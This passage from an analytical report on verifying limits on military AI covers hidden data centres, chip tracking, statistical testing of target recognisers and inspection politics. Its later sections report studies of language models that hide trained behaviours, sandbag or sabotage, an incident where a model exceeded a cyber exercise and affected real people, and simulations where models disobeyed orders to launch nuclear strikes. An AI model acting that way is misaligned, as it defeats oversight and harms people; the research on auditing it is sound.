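These small models can make a large military difference. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation, including guidance on the final approach to the target, raised the strike success rate from between 10 and 20 per cent to between 70 and 80 per cent. An attack that used to take eight or nine drones may now take one or two. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a per cent of the number it built that year. According to the KSE Institute (2025), a research centre in Kyiv, by 2025 drones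 were engaging 80 to 85 per cent of targets at the front, and Ukraine could build 10 million a year. If a country with that capacity secretly put a forbidden model on one drone in a hundred, it would have 100,000 such drones within a year. Verification that missed a violation of that size would fail Nitze's test.

CSIS found in early 2025 that full autonomy had not yet reached the battlefield and that people still decided whether to attack. In August 2026, a Russian drone chose its own target.

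### Looking for large data centres

A state that wants to train a frontier model in secret has to hide thousands of chips and the heat they give off. Koopmanschap and Barten work out what a satellite could see at sites of different sizes. A site with 10,000 H100s has to get rid of about 10 megawatts of heat, which normally takes large cooling towers, yet the computers fit into a building of only 2,000 square metres. That combination is unusual, since in the United States only 3 per cent of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones.

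A site with 1,000 chips can use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket. One with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

Joshua Clymer built an image-recognition program to find data centres in satellite pictures, and its results show the same drop in detection. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four below that. The sample was small, and Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their estimate of what satellites can find rests on this single analysis. Intelligence agencies may well do better.

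The owners of those sites were not trying to hide them. Wasil and colleagues list ways to hide a site, such as building underground, pumping the heat into a lake, or putting the computers inside a power plant. If an owner takes such steps, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the largest of these would be difficult to conceal. At half their maximum speed, 10,000 of these chips would complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about eight months, and 100,000 would need a little over three weeks. Satellites might therefore miss a site big enough to train a frontier model.

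It will also get easier to stay below 10 megawatts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that computing per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, in less than two and a half years, a site drawing under 10 megawatts could match one that draws 30 today.

Finding a data centre does not reveal what happens inside it. The research group Epoch AI maps American data centres using satellite images and building permits. It warns in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that even a perfect analysis of a site may not identify its users, because the companies that rent the computers sometimes keep the arrangement secret. An army could also secretly rent space in a civilian data centre, and the site would look the same in satellite images.

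### Reading the electricity meters

Parshall argues that electricity records could reveal sites far too small for a satellite to find. Sixteen H100s draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, roughly as much as 20 American households. Utilities already find smaller loads. Sacramento's utility picked out customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts and passed their names to the police. To find cannabis growers who were stealing electricity, British Columbia's utility compared the power entering parts of its network with the power its meters recorded, and it cut the annual theft by more than 80 per cent. Parshall estimates that each grower used 20 to 40 kilowatts.

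Computers that train models also draw power at an unusually steady rate. Parshall examined measurements from 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, about the load of 30 H100s. Only six had an average load above 90 per cent of their peak in a typical month. If that share held for the roughly 492,000 American commercial buildings of this size, inspectors would have about 3,700 to visit.

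A careful cheat would hide the computers behind the meter of a large factory. Parshall assumes that the factory must use at least five times as much power as the computers, or someone would notice the increase. To train a model with 10²⁷ operations in two years, a cheat would need about 20,000 H100s drawing 32 megawatts. Only about 50 industrial sites in the United States, such as refineries and steel mills, are big enough to hide that. The estimate is favourable to the cheat, because the chips would have to run at about 80 per cent of their rated speed the whole time. At half speed the job would take about 32,000 chips and 51 megawatts, so fewer sites would be big enough.

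Parshall chose two years as the target for finding a hidden site because better chips and methods overtake a longer training run. The figure is not a forecast of how long a site would last.

A cheat could also split the work among many small sites, each harder to spot than a large one. A run of 10²⁶ operations in two years would take about 3,200 chips at half speed, or 200 sites with 16 chips each, ignoring the extra computing needed to coordinate the sites. If inspectors had only a 2 per cent chance of finding each site, independently of the others, they would still have a 98 per cent chance (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰) of finding at least one.

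*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is much less hopeful about detection through electricity use, judging that even 5,000 H100s, drawing about 6 megawatts, are probably too few to stand out. Much of the difference depends on who is monitoring whom. Parshall mainly considers private violators, and the method needs readings from inside the national grid, which a government can obtain from its own utilities. A government that is itself cheating can withhold the readings, falsify them, or run the computers from its own generators, which Parshall leaves for later work. Grid monitoring would therefore help a government enforce a treaty at home, but it would be much less useful to a rival unless the rival could put its own sensors on the grid.

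It would not help either of them find the small detector. One H100 draws less power than many electric kettles.

### Counting chips instead of buildings

*Mechanisms* recommends tracking chips rather than data centres, because small sites are easy to miss. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could follow new ones from the factory. Chips that already exist are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could name the owners of 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips it counted worldwide. They expect that further tracing would still leave about a million unaccounted for.

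Smuggling can make such counts badly wrong. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate that smugglers brought chips equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total computing power, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, so if the central estimate is right, more than half of the smuggling left no public trace. A hidden site with 20,000 H100s would need only 3 per cent of the estimated total.

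The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, it estimates that the United States and China could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips if they agreed to search together and used manufacturers' customer records. If the estimate applied to all the chips Epoch AI counted, about 300,000 would still be missing. The group says in *Additional research for Plan A* that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

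None of these counts includes ordinary graphics cards, which can train a small detector. Koopmanschap and Barten leave these cards out of their analysis.

### Informers and intelligence

Insiders may be a better source of evidence than satellites, at least for large projects. Suppose each member of a secret project has a 1 per cent chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others. With 287 people, as on GPT-4, the chance that at least one talks that year is 94 per cent (1 − 0.99²⁸⁷). With five people, it is 5 per cent. If greater loyalty reduced each person's chance to 0.1 per cent, which seems plausible in a country at war, the chance of a leak would fall to 25 per cent for the large project and 0.5 per cent for the small one.

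Governments can try to encourage insiders to report forbidden development. Wasil and colleagues point to the US financial regulator, which pays informers 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. Three people who exposed the misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch received awards totalling $83 million. An engineer who reports a secret weapons project risks far more than a banker, and the state may prevent any contact with inspectors. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest that inspectors regularly meet staff in person. Gubrud and Altmann propose that each country's law require soldiers and citizens to refuse forbidden work and report it.

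Intelligence agencies have had some success against a harder target, secret nuclear programmes. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) counts four uncovered since 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. The count excludes any that are still secret, so it does not give a success rate. Nuclear programmes also need reactors or enrichment plants, so they are comparable to a large data centre but not to a workshop. Harack and colleagues conclude that a state working alone can learn the broad outline of another state's computing, such as its investment in chips and power, but cannot count on learning in detail what the chips do.

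### Tests that outsiders might see

In an argument that does not depend on computing, Gubrud and Altmann wrote in 2013 that a militarily potent autonomous weapon would probably need extensive development and testing while it operated on its own. They said work on that scale would be difficult to hide, especially if a treaty clearly banned it.

Two later findings support them. CSIS describes Ukrainian work on swarms, in which drones coordinate their own movements, as small-scale experiments that still needed substantial advances in software and communications. An army would be unlikely to rely on such a weapon in a war without first flying it in large numbers. Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that a model can fail in surroundings unlike those it was trained in, for example by misidentifying vehicles in a desert after training in forests. Simulation can replace part of the testing, but the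 developer chooses what to include in the simulator and may leave out conditions that make the model fail in the field. An army would therefore still have to fly the swarm over several kinds of terrain, with targets and decoys on the ground, before relying on it. Satellites could photograph these tests, and hundreds of people would know about them.

What the observers saw might still mislead them. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry. People steered the machines remotely, but someone watching from above could easily have taken them for autonomous weapons. Conversely, a state could present an autonomous test as a remotely piloted exercise. Foreign aircraft listening for radio signals might notice that a large swarm had too few control links for remote piloting, unless the state transmitted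 dummy signals.

An army at war can also test a weapon on the enemy instead of at a test range. Simmons-Edler and colleagues worry that governments may even look for conflicts in which to test such systems. A test flight is hard to pick out among thousands of real attacks, and the enemy may be the only one able to notice that the drones have started to behave differently.

The argument that forbidden development can be detected is weakest for small changes. A few technicians could check that a tank recogniser now also marks people by flying one drone over a field where volunteers are walking.

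### Which systems outsiders could detect

Outsiders have almost no chance of detecting the development of small models that recognise targets or steer a drone over its last few hundred metres, because everything needed is cheap, common and useful for permitted work, and the project may involve only a handful of people. Any limit on these models would have to rely on what inspectors can learn from the finished weapon or its use.

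Large models that an army trains from scratch are much easier to detect. Outsiders would very probably find an unconcealed site above 10 megawatts, and a project with hundreds of staff is hard to keep secret for years. A determined government would be harder to catch, and the published estimates are too uncertain to give a probability. Even after finding the site, outsiders would need an informer or an inspection to learn that the model was forbidden.

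A general model that an army adapts for planning or target selection falls between these two cases. Outsiders can see the original training, which its developer often announces, but not the brief adaptation that follows. Evidence of the adaptation is most likely to come from leaks by staff and contractors.

The training of a large swarm might stay hidden, but the flight tests and the production of thousands of aircraft probably would not. Rivals could then have months of warning that a new weapon was coming, more than they would get for any small model. They would not learn from the tests or production whether the swarm needed a person's approval to attack.

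## Whether a trained model can be shown to obey a limit

Suppose the state has given the inspectors its tank recogniser, and they must establish that it marks tanks and not people. Thomas Reinhold, who proposed separate limits on data, categories, models and weapons, suggests running the model on test images to see what it marks.

The inspectors need only the model's answers for this. The state can keep the weights on a guarded computer while the inspectors bring their pictures and take away a list of scores. They need the scores because an army can lower the threshold for an attack after the test, say from 90 per cent to 60. With them, an inspector can work out what the recogniser would mark at either level.

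### How much a clean test proves

Suppose the inspectors show the recogniser 3,000 pictures of people and it never marks one as a target. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.1 per cent. The inspectors can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. As a rule of thumb, this upper bound is three divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to 0.01 per cent would take 30,000 pictures with no failures.

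Even a recogniser that was not trained to mark people will sometimes mark one, because a person crouching in bad light can look like part of a vehicle. A treaty would therefore have to state a permitted failure rate. Three failures in 3,000 pictures would raise the upper bound on the recogniser's failure rate to about 0.26 per cent. A recogniser trained to mark people would normally do so far more often, so inspectors would catch it quickly. If it marked even one person in ten, they would have a 99.5 per cent chance of catching it with 50 pictures.

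The trials also have to be independent. Three thousand frames from a video of one soldier provide little more evidence than a single trial. If inspectors photographed 100 people 30 times each, and the model treated every picture of the same person alike, they would have 100 independent trials rather than 3,000, and finding no failures would only put the failure rate below 3 per cent.

More importantly, the limit holds only for conditions like those in the test. If inspectors wanted separate results for 8 kinds of terrain, 6 kinds of weather, 4 times of day, 5 altitudes and 10 kinds of clothing, they would have 9,600 combinations to test, and 3,000 pictures of each would come to 28.8 million. At 30 billion operations a picture, one H100 running at half speed could process them all in about half an hour. Taking the pictures would be harder. Inspectors could generate many of them by computer,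 but then the result would depend on how realistic the simulation was.

Unlike a comparison of hashes, a test is still useful after the army retrains the model, because inspectors can repeat it on every new version. Testing the model on three thousand pictures would take less than a second. The pictures would have to stay secret, since a state that had them could train the model to pass.

### Why combat is different

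Armed forces already know that a good score on stored pictures is not enough to predict how a system will perform. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) describes several kinds of test in *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024). One measures the model's performance on data, and others cover how it works inside a larger system and with its human users. In operational testing, the system performs representative missions in a realistic environment against realistic adversaries.

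The biggest problem for the statistics is that the enemy chooses many of the conditions in a war. The 0.1 per cent limit depends on test pictures and combat pictures coming from the same mixture of conditions. As Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, "the adversary always gets a vote". If the enemy finds the disguise that fools the recogniser once in 10,000 test pictures, it can put that disguise on every tank. If the recogniser's owner responds by accepting lower scores, the drones will mark more things that are not tanks, including people.

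Experts from rival countries agree on much of this. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises 22 practices that American, Chinese, Indian and European experts drew up over nearly two years. Testers should work under conditions as close as possible to real use, include rare and extreme cases, and plan for adversaries who try to deceive the model. They should check for hazards again before an army uses the system in a new setting. The practices are for an army testing its own weapons, so they do not cover how a foreign inspector would carry out these tests.

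An inspector would start with less knowledge than the army's own testers, who already say they have too little. The Pentagon's operational test office argues in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) that many research methods for testing models do not suit defence programmes, because one organisation develops the system and another tests it. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) says that technical scores may not match performance in operations, and recommends contracts that require suppliers to disclose which parts of a system use AI.

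For the tank recogniser, these problems are serious but manageable. Inspectors could require tests in snow and in summer, publish the conditions tested, and treat the results as valid only under those conditions. Anyone can check the model's answer by looking at the picture.

### What a neutron detector could settle

Inspectors under the INF Treaty had firmer evidence, because neutron readings could distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25. The Soviet Union planned to convert some SS-20 bases for the SS-25, and American negotiators feared that a sealed SS-25 canister might hide an SS-20. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so the canisters gave off different patterns of fast neutrons. FAS's *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes how the two countries used this difference.

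1. In the summer of 1989, American inspectors measured both missiles at two Soviet bases. Their Soviet escorts confirmed the readings, which became the benchmark.
2. At later inspections, the Americans measured only the outside of each canister, and both sides recorded the data.
3. If a reading was within 50 per cent of the benchmark, the missile did not count as one the treaty covered.
4. If the difference was larger, the Soviet side had to open the canister and let the inspectors look.
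5. Whatever the readings, the inspectors could choose one canister at random and have it opened.

Inspectors could accept a tolerance as wide as 50 per cent because they only had to tell three warheads from one. If three similar warheads gave off about three times as many neutrons as one, the reading would be 200 per cent above the benchmark. Inspectors also used neutron detectors under New START, to confirm that objects were non-nuclear, as *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* (2018) reports.

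Fujimoto and Benz use the INF case to show what AI verification lacks. The detector measured something present in the canister that day, whereas a limit on a model concerns what it will do later, in conditions nobody has seen yet. The two sides could also settle a dispute by opening the canister and counting what was inside, but inspectors who open a model find millions of numbers.

### Looking inside the model

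Interpretability research, which tries to make those numbers readable, usually requires the weights, or at least the intermediate values the model calculates on the way to an answer. For the tank recogniser, the inspector needs to know whether detecting a person raises or lowers the score for "target". Finding an internal detector of people would prove very little, because a recogniser that has learned to avoid targeting people probably has to recognise them first.

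In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether current tools can answer that sort of question. They trained 720 small language models to answer yes or no, each following a hidden rule based on one to four of the ten facts in a request. One model might say yes, for example, only when oversight was low, logging was off and the risk was above 70. An AI examiner saw ten requests with a model's answers and had to predict the model's answers to 90 others. Some examiners also received the output of one interpretability tool.

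When a model gave an accurate explanation of its rule, that explanation worked as well as any tool. When it gave no explanation or a false one, the best tools, which estimate how much the answer would shift if each fact changed slightly, raised the accuracy of the predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points. Several better-known methods, including one that breaks the intermediate values into separate concepts, gave no reliable benefit because they mostly detected which facts the request contained rather than which ones decided the answer.

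This result is discouraging because the conditions were favourable. Zhong and colleagues knew that every model had a short rule and which ten facts it could use. They expect tools that do poorly here to do no better on real audits. The tools might do better on a small image recogniser than on the language models in the experiment, but inspectors can already test a recogniser's outputs with little effort.

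An inspector would also need to know how often a tool misses a behaviour. Researchers estimate this by planting a behaviour in a model and seeing whether the tool finds it. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, found that the estimate depends heavily on how researchers plant the behaviour. They gave small language models one of three harmless habits, such as bringing up submarines when a conversation turned to military matters. They used seven training methods to produce 61 models, and adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often.

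Four interpretability tools gave very different results for the same habit, depending on how researchers had trained it into the model. The tools often did worse when researchers had mixed the habit into the model's ordinary training, which is closer to what a developer would do, than when they had added it afterwards. A tool's results on laboratory models may therefore be a poor guide to how well it would work on a defence ministry's model, because the ministry chooses its own training methods.

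### Finding a planted behaviour

Much of the strongest evidence comes from blind tests, in which one group trains an unwanted behaviour into a model and another group looks for it. The largest of these tests, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), used 56 language models, each trained to show one of 14 behaviours and rarely disclose it. One behaviour was subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

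An AI examiner investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The results depended on the access the examiner had.

- With ordinary conversation alone, the examiner succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs.
- With a helper model that wrote many varied prompts for it, it reached 58 per cent. This still required only queries.
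- With tools that read or altered the model's internal values, it improved from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest models. On those that their makers had trained most firmly against confessing, these tools left it 3 to 4 points worse off than conversation alone.

Access to the weights sometimes made the examiner less successful, because it followed false leads or failed to turn a useful clue into the right guess. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all tools was 22 per cent. The examiner was a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might do better. But unlike an inspector, it could take for granted that every model it examined had something to find.

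People have had mixed results too. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four human teams found a hidden objective in an earlier game. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game at the UK's AI Security Institute, in which examiners had to identify both the models that hid part of their ability in tests and those that did not. Their opponents trained five language models. Two hid part of their ability, and the other three did not but had odd behaviors, such as overusing double negatives.

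In 160 hours, the examiners questioned the models, read their answers and measured their internal values. They classified one of the five correctly, missing one of the two guilty models and accusing all three honest ones. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, they classified two correctly. One internal measurement pointed to a guilty model on many tasks, but the odd habits also triggered it.

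Taylor and colleagues stress that one team and ten models, including those from a practice game, are too few to give a reliable error rate. The false accusations are still a warning for arms control, because inspections give states no reason to comply if inspectors accuse honest states as readily as dishonest ones.

The best result comes from an easier case, in which the sabotaging models had not been taught to evade an audit. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two harmless ones. An automated examiner produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher given two hours to review the results identified all five models correctly. The automated examiner's report exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because averaging the results hid clear evidence in individual conversations.

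So examiners can find flagrant misbehaviour quickly, at least when the model does not try to hide it. They also need tests that resemble the model's real work. The saboteur models misbehaved mainly on Anthropic's internal tasks, and the researchers had real examples of those tasks to work from. For a model that helps plan military operations, the equivalent examples would be among the army's most closely guarded secrets.

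### Retraining the model to see what it can do

Retraining was the most effective detection method in the game that Taylor and colleagues describe. After training on a single correct answer to a test question, each model that had been hiding its ability showed it in full. An examiner who needs to know the most a model can do might therefore retrain it slightly before testing it. This requires access to the weights, or a sealed computer that retrains the model for the examiner. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) proposes a related method: retraining only a fraction of the weights and treating fast learning as a sign that the behaviour was already there. The result depends critically on choosing the right fraction.

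The drawback is that honest models can also improve, as some did in the game. This problem would be acute for the tank recogniser, because even an honest one needs very little retraining to mark people. An inspector who retrained it and found that it could mark people would learn nothing about the state's intentions. Retraining from scratch on the declared data would be more informative, since it shows what the developer taught the model.

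### What a general model will do in a crisis

The language model that a headquarters uses for planning is much harder to test than the recogniser, because its inputs and answers can be about anything. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) considers it significantly harder to test whether a model will misbehave when it has the chance than to test what it can do. A model can behave differently under test than in real use, so Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) examined four leading models both for sabotage and for their ability to tell tests from real use.

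Tests can show that a general-purpose model oversteps its instructions. In 2026 UK AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. The testers had left internet access on, and the safeguards against cyber misuse were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. If the runs were independent, the true rate for that exercise was probably between 11 and 35 per cent. That figure cannot be applied to other tasks, and 43 clean runs would not have shown that the model was safe on them.

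A developer has far more access to its models than any inspector would, and even that has not been enough to confidently rule out misalignment, meaning that a model might pursue aims its developer did not intend. In August 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low, but its *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that some misalignment may appear only in certain contexts and be harder to find than the company expects. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, an outside evaluation group, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tended to agree that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They found the evidence far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. They worked only from Anthropic's own report, so an examiner with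 direct access might have reached a firmer view either way.

Crises add difficulties that more access would not remove. Fujimoto and Benz review two sets of simulations in which language models made decisions for governments or armed forces. In the first, from 2024, all five models tended to escalate early on, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. In the second, from 2025, some of the 12 newer models tested disobeyed a supervisor's orders and launched simulated nuclear strikes. All these models are now old, and current ones may behave better. But 3,000 simulations without a failure would only put an upper bound on the failure rate in crises like the simulated ones, and there have been too few real nuclear crises to check how closely the simulations resemble them.

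Examiners might not agree on the correct answer. In September 1983, the Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to report an attack to the leadership, but he correctly judged it a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. An examiner grading by the manual would have marked Petrov's decision as a failure.

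A rule that the model must refuse certain orders, such as choosing people to attack, would be somewhat easier to check. In its tests of models from six companies, Anthropic (2026) distinguishes harm that a user asks for from harm that a model does for its own reasons. Inspectors can test for the first kind by giving the forbidden order in thousands of wordings. They would learn more if they could also read the model's written reasoning, which Souly and colleagues had in full for Anthropic's models but not for OpenAI's GPT-5.

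A model's refusal during testing is evidence only about the version tested. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026) summarises a proof that a model can pass every query-based test and still become severely misaligned after one apparently harmless training step.

### Which rules inspectors could test

The table lists four possible rules from most to least testable, assuming that inspectors have the model and nobody changes it afterwards.

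| Rule | Access needed | What inspectors could establish today |
|---|---|---|
| A recogniser marks tanks and does not mark people | Its scores on the inspectors' pictures | A maximum failure rate for the conditions in the test |
| A general model refuses orders to choose people as targets | Its answers, and preferably its written reasoning | That it breaks the rule, if it does so in a test; a clean result is much weaker evidence |
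| A recogniser could not easily learn to mark people | The weights, or a sealed computer that retrains the model | Very little, because most good recognisers could learn it |
| A general model will not escalate a crisis | Unknown, since even the weights are not enough | How it behaved in particular simulations |

Only the first rule comes close to the INF standard. Before the test, both sides could agree on the pictures, what counts as a failure and the permitted failure rate, much as they agreed on a benchmark and a tolerance for neutron measurements. The test would give a probability of failure under stated conditions, which is weaker evidence than a count of warheads but enough to catch a recogniser that regularly marks people.

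Interpretability tools could help with the last rule, but only if they improve a great deal. An inspector would need a tool that finds a dangerous tendency however the developer trained the model, rarely reports one that isn't there, and gives results that experts from both countries accept. The tools tested in 2025 and 2026 failed the first two requirements on models far simpler than those armed forces now use for planning.

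## Whether states would accept the inspection required

An army that lets foreign inspectors test its tank-recognition software may show a future enemy how to hide tanks from the software. Other inspections of military AI carry similar risks, so a state may refuse inspection even when it has nothing forbidden to hide. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think this problem largely explains why arms control of any kind is so rare.

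### Too little information and too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why two states seldom agree on a balance of forces without an arms race, even though doing so would save both a great deal of money. Fear of cheating does not fully explain this, because a state could remove the need for trust by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time.

They argue that inspections must reveal enough for the other side to catch cheating, but not so much that it would gain more by exploiting the information, in a war or an arms race, than by keeping the agreement. If catching cheating requires revealing more than that, no inspection system will satisfy both states.

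The minimum depends on how tempting it is to cheat. Suppose a state values an agreement at 10 and a forbidden weapon at 40, both measured against what it would have if the agreement collapsed. Trying to build the weapon in secret costs 1 and has a 10 per cent chance of success in a given period, so the expected gain is 0.1 × 40 − 1 = 3. The state loses the 10 if the weapon works, because its rival then learns of it, or if inspectors catch the attempt first. If inspectors catch a share *d* of attempts, the expected loss is (0.1 + 0.9*d*) × 10, which reaches 3 when *d* is about 22 per cent. If the chance of success doubles to 20 per cent, inspectors have to catch 62.5 per cent of attempts. (This simplifies Coe and Vaynman's model, which also discounts the future.)

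Suppose that inspections able to catch more than half of all attempts would reveal too many secrets. Any detection rate between 22 and 50 per cent would then support an agreement on the slower weapon, but no acceptable rate would be high enough for the faster one. A model that technicians can retrain in days resembles the faster weapon, and it could also stay hidden after it worked. If inspections were the only way to discover a working weapon, the minimum detection rate would rise to 30 per cent for the slower weapon and 70 per cent for the faster one.

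In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections revealed no secrets, an agreement would always be possible, however much one side wanted to cheat. The risk that rivals will cheat therefore rules out an agreement only when catching them would take more openness than the inspected state can safely allow.

### What past inspections gave away

After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq obstructed some of the UN's searches for weapons of mass destruction, although it had suspended its programmes by 1996. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein did this to protect himself. The United States was helping his opponents, and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams. The most disputed sites were his palaces and the offices of a security service that had concealed the weapons programmes and also guarded his life. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.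 A state that refuses to let inspectors examine its drones might also be protecting itself rather than hiding a violation.

Between the world wars, the British Admiralty opposed inspections because they might reveal that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and ministers feared that France would stop believing in Britain's promise to defend it. The great powers agreed to limit battleships, which spies could see under construction, but not aircraft or armies.

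Negotiators of the INF Treaty made inspections easier to accept by narrowing them. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept them itself. It later proposed continuous monitoring at only one missile factory, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders concluded that inspections would embarrass their generals more than weaken the country.

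These cases fit the theory well, but Coe and Vaynman chose them. Better relations between Moscow and Washington also helped the INF Treaty. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* summarises a 2026 book in which Vaynman gives domestic politics a larger role and argues that uncertainty from a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible.

### Technology with civilian uses

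In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe extend the theory to technology that civilians also use. They ask how easily an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one, and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. If the versions look alike, inspectors need to see more. If the technology is widely used, inspectors also learn more about other weapons and products. The table gives examples of each combination.

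| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since 1970: several treaties | Warships and aircraft: treaties with restricted inspections or none |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: a treaty with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, and drones since 2006: no treaty |

Military drones became harder to distinguish from civilian ones as cheap commercial models spread. Soviet missiles became easier to distinguish from space rockets. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. By the early 1970s its missiles were in silos and its space rockets were still on open pads, so American analysts could tell them apart. Coe and Vaynman give more of the credit for the later agreement to better satellites. Both explanations are plausible, but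 the one about silos implies that states can make a weapon easier to inspect by changing its design, for example by adding a checkpoint to a drone's release mechanism.

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the worst group, with drones and cyber weapons. The purpose of military AI is hard to see without access to its inner workings, and many other systems will depend on the same techniques. But they are extrapolating, because AI was not one of the 24 technologies they studied. They scored 29 historical episodes themselves and report strong support for their theory in 23, moderate support in one and neutral results in five.

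Inspecting for nuclear weapons tends to reveal fewer unrelated secrets than inspecting for biological weapons, which makes it easier for states to accept. An inspector in a uranium enrichment plant learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they also saw that inspections could reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb. A fermenter, by contrast, can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the building around it may contain many valuable commercial processes.

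Negotiations on a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) attributes the failure partly to this feature of the technology and partly to ordinary disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls. The Chemical Weapons Convention suggests that the politics mattered a good deal. Vaynman and Volpe score chemical and modern biological technology the same, since in both fields military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is common in industry but not in armed forces. Yet states accepted intrusive inspections for chemicals. A small target recogniser is probably a harder case than either, because armies want such software in thousands of ordinary weapons.

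### What each kind of access would reveal

The proposals for monitoring military AI would require access to training data, weights, chip records, weapon code or attack records, which differ greatly in what they would reveal.

The recogniser's training pictures would reveal how sharp the army's cameras are and which foreign vehicles it has photographed. They would also reveal gaps in the training data. If only 200 of 40,000 pictures showed tanks in snow, a rival would know to attack in snow. A hash can prove that the army has not changed the data, but somebody has to look at the pictures to check the labels. A state might allow this for pictures of its own tanks on a test range, but it would very likely refuse for combat footage.

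The weights are even more sensitive. A rival with a copy could put the recogniser in its own drones, or test millions of camouflage patterns against it until one worked. A sealed computer that runs the inspectors' pictures through the model would keep the weights secret, but its answers would still leak information. Yes-or-no answers for 3,000 pictures amount to 3,000 bits. If the computer reported only the number of failures, inspectors would still learn the failure rate, and the result would fit in 12 bits, or 24 if it were reported for two score thresholds.

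Privacy protection probably helps most here, but it has a loophole. A dishonest inspector could fill the test with pictures of tanks under one kind of netting and infer from the total how well that netting works. The state could examine the pictures afterwards to check for this, but the inspectors would then need new ones for the next test.

Chip records reveal more about a country than about any single weapon. Daley points out that they could show how fast a state can mobilise computing, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do secret work. Mauricio Baker, who later led the RAND report on verifying AI agreements, is more hopeful in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). Baker notes that nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the superpowers told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. If engineers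 can develop secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing the work on them, Baker thinks the remaining worries would be no worse than those states accepted for nuclear arms control.

Daley would reply that chip records may become more revealing over time. A rival can store them, combine them with satellite images and job advertisements, and analyse them years later with better AI. Coe and Vaynman expected better sensors to help arms control by letting states check more from outside. Daley accepts that they can, but argues that the same tools make each disclosure riskier, so the inspected state offers less data, which leaves the inspectors with more doubt and leads them to ask for more. Daley wants the inspected state to be able to verify what the monitoring system collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced information leaks in six limited tasks, but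 not in a full system facing a hostile state.

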